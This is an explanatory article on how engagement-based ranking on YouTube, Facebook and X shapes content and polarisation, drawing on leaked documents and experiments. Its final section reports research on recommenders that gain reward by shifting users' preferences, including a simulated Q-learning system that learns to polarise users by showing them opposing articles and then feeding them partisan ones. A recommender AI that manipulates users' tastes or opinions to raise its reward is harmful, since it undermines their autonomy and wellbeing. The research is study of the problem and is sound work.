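In both the second and third rows, a platform that measures session length records a rise from 5 to 6 items, although the user gains in one case and loses in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches about 0.71, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness changes, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. They connect this to people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

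More moreish content can be better for users, up to a point. Suppose the value of each item also rises with moreishness, from 1.5 when p is 0 towards 2.3 as p approaches 1. The user is then best off when p is 0.5, with sessions of 6 items and a utility of 3.5. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.86, with sessions of almost 11 items and a utility of zero. A platform that rewarded engagement would help its users until p reached 0.5, but it couldn't tell from the session data when it had gone too far.

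Retention is also an unreliable safeguard in the model. Users in the first four rows all keep coming back, because each visit is worth at least slightly more to them than staying away. Daily active users would therefore hold steady while utility fell from 2.5 to 0.2. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how moreish any real feed is. It also assumes that users predict their own behaviour well and that their considered preferences should take priority, which someone who enjoys an unplanned evening of videos might dispute. The harm in the model does not depend on greed, because the platform aims only to make its users happy.

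### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

In 2010 YouTube's researchers described click-through rate as one of the main measures of its recommendations, alongside session length and clicks that led to substantial viewing. A click reflects what someone expects from a title and thumbnail, so uploaders could attract clicks with misleading ones. YouTube admitted in a 2012 blog post that its features had favoured videos that drew clicks over videos that kept people watching.

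That year YouTube changed the reward. Cunningham and colleagues describe the new objective as a combination of clicks and watch time, while Cunningham's essay mentions only watch time. In 2016, Covington and colleagues at YouTube described the ranking objective as generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression.

Suppose one video has a 10% chance of being clicked but most people leave after a minute, and another has a 4% chance but people stay for six minutes. The first video ranks higher by clicks, but the second ranks higher by expected watch time, at 0.24 minutes per impression compared with 0.10.

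YouTube reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. The accounts cited here give no figures, but the company's explanation is plausible, because an uploader can attract a click with a misleading thumbnail more easily than they can hold a viewer's interest for several minutes. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop likewise thought that longer and more effortful actions were better signs of retention. But watch time still measures engagement, and it has the weakness that Kleinberg and colleagues identified: a viewer may stay out of interest or because the next video starts before they have decided to leave.

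### Facebook rewards "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook also looked for a deeper kind of engagement to reward, and chose conversation. It did not publish its ranking weights, so most of the details come from internal documents that former product manager Frances Haugen disclosed to the Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress, and that journalists reported on in 2021.

From 2017, before the overhaul, Facebook's formula counted an emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) as five likes, according to leaked documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company wanted to reverse a decline in posting and conversation, and reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than tapping "like". In public it said that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". A staff member asked whether the weighting would favour controversial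 posts over agreeable ones, in an exchange that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces. Another warning concerned spam, abuse and clickbait.

In late 2017 Facebook adopted a broader measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI). According to a leaked note reported in Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to choose its weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to estimate how many new posts this feedback would lead people to write. The weights therefore partly reflected what users valued and partly what would keep them posting.

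Facebook gave a like one point, a reaction or a reshare without text five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. A comment generally counted as significant if it had at least five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how close the two people were, by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Ten significant comments between strangers would therefore earn 90 points, whether the exchange was friendly or an argument.

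When Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but that the time would be more valuable, since research suggested that interacting with people was better for well-being than passively watching videos. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from training videos and memos that managers were also motivated by a fear that falling engagement would eventually lead people to leave.

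The change mostly worked by the company's commercial measures. It slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz reported that time spent fell, but according to a 2019 note quoted by Metz it rose, at least in the feed. However, MSI reduced daily use on Android phones in India, and by September 2018 Facebook had moved 11 countries to a mix of MSI and video.

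In repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said that their feeds had got worse. However, one memo found that people considered posts from close connections more meaningful and trustworthy. Hagey and Horwitz report that the extra emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. They also report that internal researchers found misinformation and toxic posts unusually common among reshares.

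### How publishers and parties adapted

Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, had announced to publishers that Page posts that generated conversation would rank higher. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain about the results. He cited a list in which BuzzFeed accused nearly all white people of making certain remarks. According to Hagey and Horwitz, the post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Self-care articles and news videos had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

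BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a reason to blame the formula, but Facebook's own researchers partly supported him. A leaked memo from November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments were more negative, and that the same was true for 13 other publishers and domains. Its author expected some publishers to exploit this at their audience's expense.

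Political parties described the same pressure. In a leaked report from April 2019, the social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The parties were describing their own conduct, and may have found it convenient to blame Facebook. But they had little to gain by telling Facebook they had become more negative, and their accounts match what the point scale rewarded.

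Evidence about public debate as a whole is harder to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new formula launched. The tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics and angry reactions prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but Nieman Lab cautioned that the same stories might have become prominent without a boost from the algorithm. Experiments have found much less evidence that ranking also changed users' political attitudes.

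### The falling price of anger

In 2018, Facebook lowered the weight of all reactions from five likes to four. The following year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on low-quality civic news, misinformation, toxic posts and anti-vaccine content. A proposal to weight emotions differently circulated that year, but managers rejected a worldwide version at the last minute because they were wary of judging between emotions. Some employees had also defended anger, which can be essential to a protest movement against a corrupt government.

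In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to 1.5 likes, and that autumn it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Further research had shown that users disliked receiving angry reactions to their posts. Metz quotes a planning document in which staff chose between zero and 0.5 for "angry" partly by asking which would be easier to defend in public. According to the leaked documents, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not change.

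The headline "five points for anger" drew some fair criticism. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to singling out one emoji when all five had the same weight. The Cato Institute argued that rarer reactions are a stronger sign of interest than a routine like, and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Merrill and Oremus give weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At five points each, angry reactions would have supplied about 2% of the points from those three buttons. They could still greatly affect a political post's ranking, because they were concentrated on political content.

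Other parts of the formula had larger effects. Live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts, until Facebook capped the multiplier at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Scores also had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some reached a billion, so a harmful post could stay at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved its score as a penalty.

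### Removing comments and shares from political ranking

Facebook's integrity team, which worked on harmful content, also wanted to remove "downstream MSI", a bonus for posts that the system predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests on civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook removed the bonus for those topics in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but she wrote in her memo that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Staff therefore had to protect a metric that Facebook had introduced as a proxy for well-being.

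Facebook took the policy further in August 2021. In *Political Content in Feeds*, the company's public log of its changes, Stepanov and Gupta (2021) announced "less emphasis" on predicted comments and shares for political posts, and more on predicted negative feedback. An internal document used stronger wording for the first two predictions, beginning "We take away all weight". Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes the line from a 2023 Wall Street Journal report. Facebook applied the change worldwide in July 2022 and said people in its tests reported seeing less content they didn't find valuable.

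The Journal's account of the internal documents was less favourable. According to Social Media Today, views of publishers that Facebook considered high-quality fell more than views of less trusted outlets, complaints about misinformation rose, and users disliked the result. After a harmful signal was removed, the ranking depended on the remaining signals, which did not reliably favour better journalism. Meta later softened its approach. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever told The Washington Times (2023) that the company had tested several options and was giving people less politics, as they had asked.

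### Facebook's defence

Facebook disputed the claim that it knew it was doing harm and carried on. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the feed already used likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested three versions before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the integrity team existed to catch them. Another spokesman, Andy Stone, noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

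The most formal reply came from the company's head of global affairs, Clegg (2021), who accused the newspaper in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* of picking quotations from single documents to make difficult trade-offs look simple. He argued that a company that rejects one researcher's proposal may have good reasons and may be trying other proposals. This is a reasonable caution about leaked memos, which record what some employees thought and not always what the company concluded. But Clegg did not discuss the MSI weights, and Lever confirmed that the angry reaction still had a weight of zero. The existence of the weights and the later cuts is therefore better supported than any claim about how much they changed politics outside Facebook.

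### Ranking objectives in 2025 and 2026

Twitter's 2023 code release showed that it gave replies heavy weight, much as Facebook did with comments. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found a file in which, taken at face value, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered for 75. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, compared with 30 likes for a significant comment on Facebook's 2018 scale.

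The version that X released in May 2026 replaced much of the old system with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the company's Grok-1 language model. The newsletter helloai quotes documentation in which X says it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. This changes how X predicts what a user will do, but the value model still needs weights. PPC Land reported that Elon Musk promised in January 2026 to publish updated code every four weeks, with notes on the changes.

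Facebook's feed relies on much the same signals as Instagram's, according to an undated public description by Meta. In 2023, Stepanov and Gupta reported in their log that Facebook was still moving away from engagement and towards predicted survey answers for political posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that Facebook's changes had made news less visible over that period. Meta revised its approach to political content again in January 2025, and by May users could switch off the default setting to see less of it.

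## Does ranking by engagement make people more polarised?

According to leaked Facebook documents, some publishers and political parties became more negative to suit the ranking formula. Whether their readers changed too is a separate question, and people debating it often confuse three claims. The exposure claim is that ranking by engagement shows users more divisive posts than they would otherwise see. The immediate-feeling claim is that those posts make people angrier, or colder towards the other side, as they read them. The lasting-attitude claim is that months or years of such a feed leave people more hostile than they would have been. Exposure doesn't guarantee a lasting change, because someone can read an infuriating post and forget it within hours.

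Hostility here usually means affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 degrees and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. Issue polarisation is how far apart people are on policies, and it can change while feelings stay the same.

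The claim that engagement ranking shows people more divisive content is well supported for X, formerly Twitter, and less clearly for Facebook. There is fairly good evidence that it affects how people feel immediately, but it remains unproven that it changes their attitudes in a lasting way. The largest experiments found no change in affective polarisation, though they could not test what years of engagement ranking do to a whole society.

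### More anger in the ranked feed

Angry posts tend to attract more engagement, but the anger in people's feeds may come from the accounts they chose to follow rather than from ranking. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for each user, hiding them behind an overlay while it collected them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed.

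Participants then rated all these tweets in random order, without being told to compare two feeds. They reported which emotions each tweet's author expressed and which they felt themselves. For political tweets, they also judged how far left or right the tweet leaned and whether its author showed animosity towards the other side.

Milli and colleagues give each difference in standard deviations, which here measure how much the chronological feed's tweets varied on that question. Psychologists commonly call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47), anxiety (0.23) and sadness (0.22). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and showed more out-group animosity, both by 0.24. The team asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets and got a similar pattern,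 so the results probably don't just reflect the participants' own political biases.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used the same data to identify which accounts benefited from ranking. In a sample balanced between left and right, ranking raised the number of participants shown a tweet from Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, from 94 to 179. The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but no news organisation made the top ten in the ranked feeds. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility overall, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for attention from Musk, verification status and posting style. Accounts that posted more agitating content gained visibility, while those that posted more about politics in general lost it. These are correlations,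 but they are what one would expect if the formula rewarded provocation more than any particular party.

However, Efstratiou and colleagues found that the accounts seen by participants on the same political side overlapped less in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, so the ranked feeds were not echo chambers. Much of the sorting by party came from whom users chose to follow.

### Posts that users say they don't want

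To check whether a feed that shows angrier posts is simply giving people what they enjoy, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Across all topics, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets the algorithm chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in their chronological feed. People still spend more time on Twitter with the ranked feed, so for politics, stated preferences conflicted with behaviour.

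*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines personal values rather than opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and personal security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts these people followed, then measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked "For You" feed.

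The researchers compared each participant's ranking of the values with the order in which the feed boosted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and −1 that they were reversed. The values in posts from followed accounts matched the participants' own fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation for the values the algorithm boosted was −0.15. This correlation was −0.23 among Democrats and only −0.04 among Republicans, and the Republican figure was slightly positive in a replication. The feed boosted posts about following rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and dependability.

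Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. When participants liked or reposted something, its values generally matched their own. The match was much weaker for posts they replied to, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative, perhaps because they were arguing with what they had read. X gives predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes, so someone who keeps rebutting posts they dislike may be shown more of them. The evidence is thin because the team had only 961 usable engagement events from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement events. They say a causal test is still needed.

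Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* summarised the study more strongly, saying that people react more readily to posts they object to than to ones they find agreeable. That claim fits some of the replies but not the likes and reposts. A post can also conflict with a reader's values without being hostile or even political, so the study is better evidence about whether the feed serves its users than about polarisation.

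If engagement misrepresents what people want, one possible remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets that each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 that the person had rated. This selection was less angry, less partisan and lower in animosity than Twitter's ranking. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Compared with the engagement ranking, the new selection did not significantly change how participants felt about either side.

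The result may partly reflect the small pool of tweets. About half were there because the engagement algorithm had selected them, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side for people to approve. In a variation, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without animosity. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

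### How people feel straight after reading

Milli and colleagues also asked participants how each political tweet made them feel about the two sides. Ranked tweets left them feeling worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08. Ranked tweets also made participants angrier (0.27), sadder (0.09) and more anxious (0.12), as well as happier. The researchers had predicted the increase in happiness but expected anger to fall, because Twitter tested its algorithms for their effect on retention and a pleasant feed should bring people back.

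These answers show that people react to individual tweets. They are weaker evidence of how an ordinary visit to Twitter affects people, because users scroll past much of what they see and nobody interrupts them with questions. Being asked about political opponents right after reading an attack on them may make people answer more negatively. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and a larger share were Democrats.

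### Turning off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram

To find out whether attitudes last, researchers have to change people's feeds for longer and survey them separately from any particular post. The best-known attempt was a set of large experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 American election. Meta recruited participants in August through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of these users a chronological feed and kept a comparison group on the usual ranked one.

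The researchers had expected the 2020 chronological feed to reduce issue polarisation, affective polarisation, political knowledge and political participation. Over three months, they detected no significant effect on either kind of polarisation, and Stars and Stripes (2023) reported little effect on political knowledge or on political behaviour away from the platforms. This was despite large changes to the feeds, which cut time spent and showed more posts from untrustworthy sources. According to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, they also contained more political content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content and more posts from moderate contacts. The experiment therefore supports the exposure claim for incivility on Facebook but is evidence against it for untrustworthy sources.

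Two companion experiments also did not change attitudes. One removed reshared posts from people's feeds. According to CITAP's summary, people saw less political news, clicked less and knew less about the news, but there was no significant effect on polarisation. The other experiment reduced content from politically like-minded sources. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that this did not change political attitudes either.

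In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham argues that these experiments were too small to settle whether social media caused much of the rise in polarisation. He calculates that changing Facebook's ranking for about six weeks altered affective polarisation by less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. An effect of 0.03 every six weeks would be very hard to detect in an experiment, but if it kept building up at the same rate, it would reach 1.1 in less than five years. There is no evidence that effects do build up in this way, and Cunningham has other reasons to doubt that social media caused much of the rise.

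Long-held attitudes may also be a poor measure of short-term effects. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies of Facebook's and Instagram's roles in the US 2020 election* points out that temporarily changing one source of information, while the others stay the same, often has no measurable effect on such attitudes. It compares the results with an internal Facebook study, in which large changes to the algorithm did not affect general measures of well-being either. Facebook's researchers concluded that future surveys should instead ask about specific experiences with content.

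Frances Haugen, who leaked the Facebook documents, objected to the experiment's timing. Stars and Stripes reported that she told an interviewer that by autumn 2020 thousands of users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would flood a chronological feed. If she is right, users in both arms of the experiment had already spent years with Facebook's recommendations, and the chronological feed removed only part of the recommendations' influence.

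### Turning X's algorithm on as well as off

Researchers could test a version of Haugen's objection on X because its users in 2023 could choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to one tab or the other for about seven weeks that summer and paid them to stay on it. About a quarter of those recruited already used the chronological tab, so some people turned the algorithm on, others turned it off, and the rest kept the feed they had. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had followed their assignment always or most of the time.

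The table gives the average effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Only the first four figures in the middle column are statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
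| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Among people who began on the chronological feed, 20% of those who stayed there considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 25% of those who switched. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 33% among those who stayed and 41% among those who switched. These shifts are sizeable for seven weeks, but people did not become more attached to a party or colder towards the other one.

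The shift in opinion matched the change in content. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts by political activists. It had 58% fewer posts by news organisations, and its average post had nearly five times as many likes. However, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's whole system as its owner ran it, so they can't say how much of the shift came from rewarding engagement and how much from other decisions. They warn that another platform, or the same one at another time, might push opinion in a different direction or not at all.

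The researchers think the effect was one-way because users kept following accounts that the algorithm had introduced. People who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological tab too. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked tab contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological tab. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already had, so they kept seeing posts from many of them.

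This could help to explain the null results at Meta, where every participant in the chronological group had previously used the ranked feed. Other explanations are possible. People who had sought out the chronological tab were older, more educated and heavier users of X, and although the researchers adjusted for such differences, they may also have differed in traits that the survey missed. A small sample can't explain why turning the algorithm off had no effect, because that part of the experiment was about three times as large as the other.

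Gauthier and colleagues found signs that the shift in policy views came from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats barely moved. They had too few participants to test this reliably, but if it is correct, X's feed could have widened the parties' disagreement over issues even though it had no effect on affective polarisation.

### Changing only the hostile posts

Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes almost everything on the screen. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published the following year, reports an experiment that targeted only the posts most likely to cause hostility. In summer 2024 the team recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans, and 1,256 of them completed the study. A browser extension intercepted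 each person's ranked feed and reordered it in about three seconds.

A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other party. The researchers classed a post as hostile to democracy or to the other side if it had at least four of the eight. Before the experiment changed anything, such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw.

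After three days without changes, the extension altered two groups' feeds for a week. In one group, it pushed these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own comparison group with an unaltered feed order.

The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, on the scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes to roughly three years of growth in affective polarisation in the United States. Nobody checked whether the effect survived the following month, so the comparison conveys the size of the effect but doesn't show that a week of a gentler feed undoes three years of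 hostility. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group.

The extension also placed short surveys in the feed. People who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness about 4 points lower. Among people who saw more hostile posts, both ratings were higher by about the same amounts. By the final survey, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on emotions, so the effect on coldness towards the other party lasted at least a day longer than the effect on anger. About three-quarters of the participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so it's unlikely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

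The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. A platform that cut hostile posts might therefore lose little engagement, although they acknowledge that a larger study could detect a small loss.

### Why the experiments disagree

The three sets of trials changed different things, so their results conflict less than the headlines suggest.

| Study | Platform and year | What changed | Duration | Effect on feelings or affective polarisation |
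|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked feed replaced by a chronological one | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranking turned on or off | Seven weeks | None detected, but policy views shifted when ranking was turned on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down or added | One week | About two degrees in the expected direction |

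Platform and period matter because the feeds contain different things. X stood out in 2024 as a place people go for politics, and Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment there during an election campaign. They excluded anyone whose feed had less than 5% political or social content. A change in political posts could hardly affect people who saw few of them. Changes of ownership matter too, and Twitter had changed owners between 2020 and the period that Gauthier and colleagues studied.

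The choice of comparison feed may matter more. A chronological feed favours accounts that post often, and it lacks the quality terms that Facebook's ranking used to demote untrustworthy sources. Removing the algorithm may therefore have removed both something that increased hostility and something that reduced it, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Stars and Stripes notes that some of Meta's internal research suggested that ranked feeds may contain higher-quality content. Piccardi and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the rest of the ranked feed in place, so they measured the effect of seeing more or fewer hostile posts rather than the effect of engagement ranking.

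Piccardi and colleagues also made a more drastic cut. Their extension removed nine in ten of the most hostile posts, whereas Milli and colleagues found a difference in animosity of about a quarter of a standard deviation between ranked and chronological feeds. Yet adding 23% more hostile posts moved feelings about as far in the other direction, so the number of posts can't be the whole explanation. Where a post appears, and whether it agrees with the reader, may matter more. The intervals are wide, so the two effects may also differ in size more than the estimates suggest.

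An effect has more time to build up over seven weeks than over one, but people also have more time to get used to a new feed and more outside events to form opinions about. Piccardi and colleagues asked their final questions the next day, when a fading reaction would still have been visible. A proper test of the claim about lasting attitudes would require tracking people for years, which none of the three studies did.

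People's existing connections also make the effect of ranking hard to isolate. Someone who has spent five years on a ranked feed has followed accounts, joined groups and made friends partly because the algorithm suggested them, so a chronological feed built from those choices still reflects the algorithm's influence. Experiments in which people leave a platform remove that influence too, and Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. But people who deactivate Facebook also lose contact with their friends there and gain free time, so the result can't be attributed to the ranking.

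The largest gap concerns the people who write the posts. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* describes a loop in which people seeking attention and status repeat whatever behaviour the algorithm rewards, and the algorithm then adjusts to their behaviour. Suppose a political party becomes more negative because negative posts reach more people, as the Polish party's staff said theirs had. Its followers will see the harsher posts in both ranked and chronological feeds. An experiment that compares the two feeds will find little difference, even if the posts have made both groups of readers more hostile.

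Trials that change one user's feed at a time can't detect whether engagement ranking leads politicians and publishers to write more hostile posts, however many people take part. Researchers would have to change the ranking for whole communities, including their politicians and publishers, and wait for the writers to adapt. The incentive to write hostile posts may be weaker than the leaked documents imply, at least on X, where Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones.

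## Can a system raise its reward by changing its users?

A recommender can get more clicks by finding posts that better suit its users' tastes, or by changing those tastes to suit the posts. An induced preference shift is a change in users' tastes caused by the recommendations, and it can happen without anyone planning it. If today's recommendations alter tomorrow's tastes, and the reward includes tomorrow's clicks, training can favour recommendations that make users easier to please or predict.

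### Five sessions of news or outrage

Suppose a feed shows a user one kind of content in each of five sessions. News gets 0.3 clicks a session. Outrage gets 0.2 the first time, when the user finds it off-putting, and 0.6 each time after that, because the user is used to it.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Outrage | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

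A short-sighted system picks whatever earns most in the current session, so it shows news every time and earns 1.5. A far-sighted system maximises the total, so it shows outrage and earns 2.6. Outrage earns more even over two sessions, and over five it is still the better choice if the system values each session at just over a quarter of the one before. Neither total measures whether the user welcomes the change.

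This complicates the case for rewarding long-term use instead of clicks, because a reward that covers months of use also credits the system for instilling tastes that raise the reward. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes raise it more than others, because more content exists to satisfy them or because strong preferences produce more engagement than mild ones.

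A short-sighted feed has no incentive to change its users, but it may still change them. If it shows outrage once, by accident or to gather data, the user's click rate for outrage rises to 0.6, and the feed will then keep showing it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. If a company keeps retraining its model on the resulting data, the model may settle at a performatively stable point, where it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. The five-session feed has two such points. At one it shows news and correctly predicts 0.2 clicks for outrage; at the other it shows outrage and correctly predicts 0.6, so it would pass an accuracy test at both. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains that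 a stable model may still have a higher error than another model would, once each model's influence on the data is taken into account. Even the model with the lowest error may be accurate because it has made people predictable. Earlier work showed that retraining settles when the model's influence is small. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that a suitably regularised version of retraining can also settle when the influence is large, provided that the data contain what Hardt calls a stable signal.

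### How selection can restore a hidden incentive

A recommender graded on accuracy can also raise its score by changing who uses the service. Suppose it predicts clicks correctly 80% of the time for half its visitors and 40% of the time for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 60%. If the less predictable half leave, accuracy rises to 80% even though no prediction has improved. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies both routes and asks whether designers can close them by making a system short-sighted.

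In one test, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Defecting added 0.5 to its current reward but subtracted 1 from its next. A program that maximises only the current reward should always defect, and simple learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs trained this way often cooperated. Each one still maximised only its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate had collected higher rewards by the time the procedure compared them, so it copied them.

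The team also built a toy news site. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the drift into the site, so the experiment shows that a training method can amplify drift but not that real news sites have it.

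One remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that any change a learner makes benefits another learner instead. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site.

Launch tests also select among systems, so they could favour a feed whose choices increase later engagement, even if that feed predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study this.

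### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a system would learn to manipulate political opinions. They call user tampering learnable when a system can gain reward by influencing its users' opinions. A system exploits tampering if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

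Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever partisan users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this simplified rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

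They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action. It showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leanings. It then switched mainly to right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half, these users were more partisan, and the recommender showed them mostly left-wing articles. Right-wing users got the reverse. The centrist user, whom the recommender couldn't polarise, got articles that matched their initial preferences.

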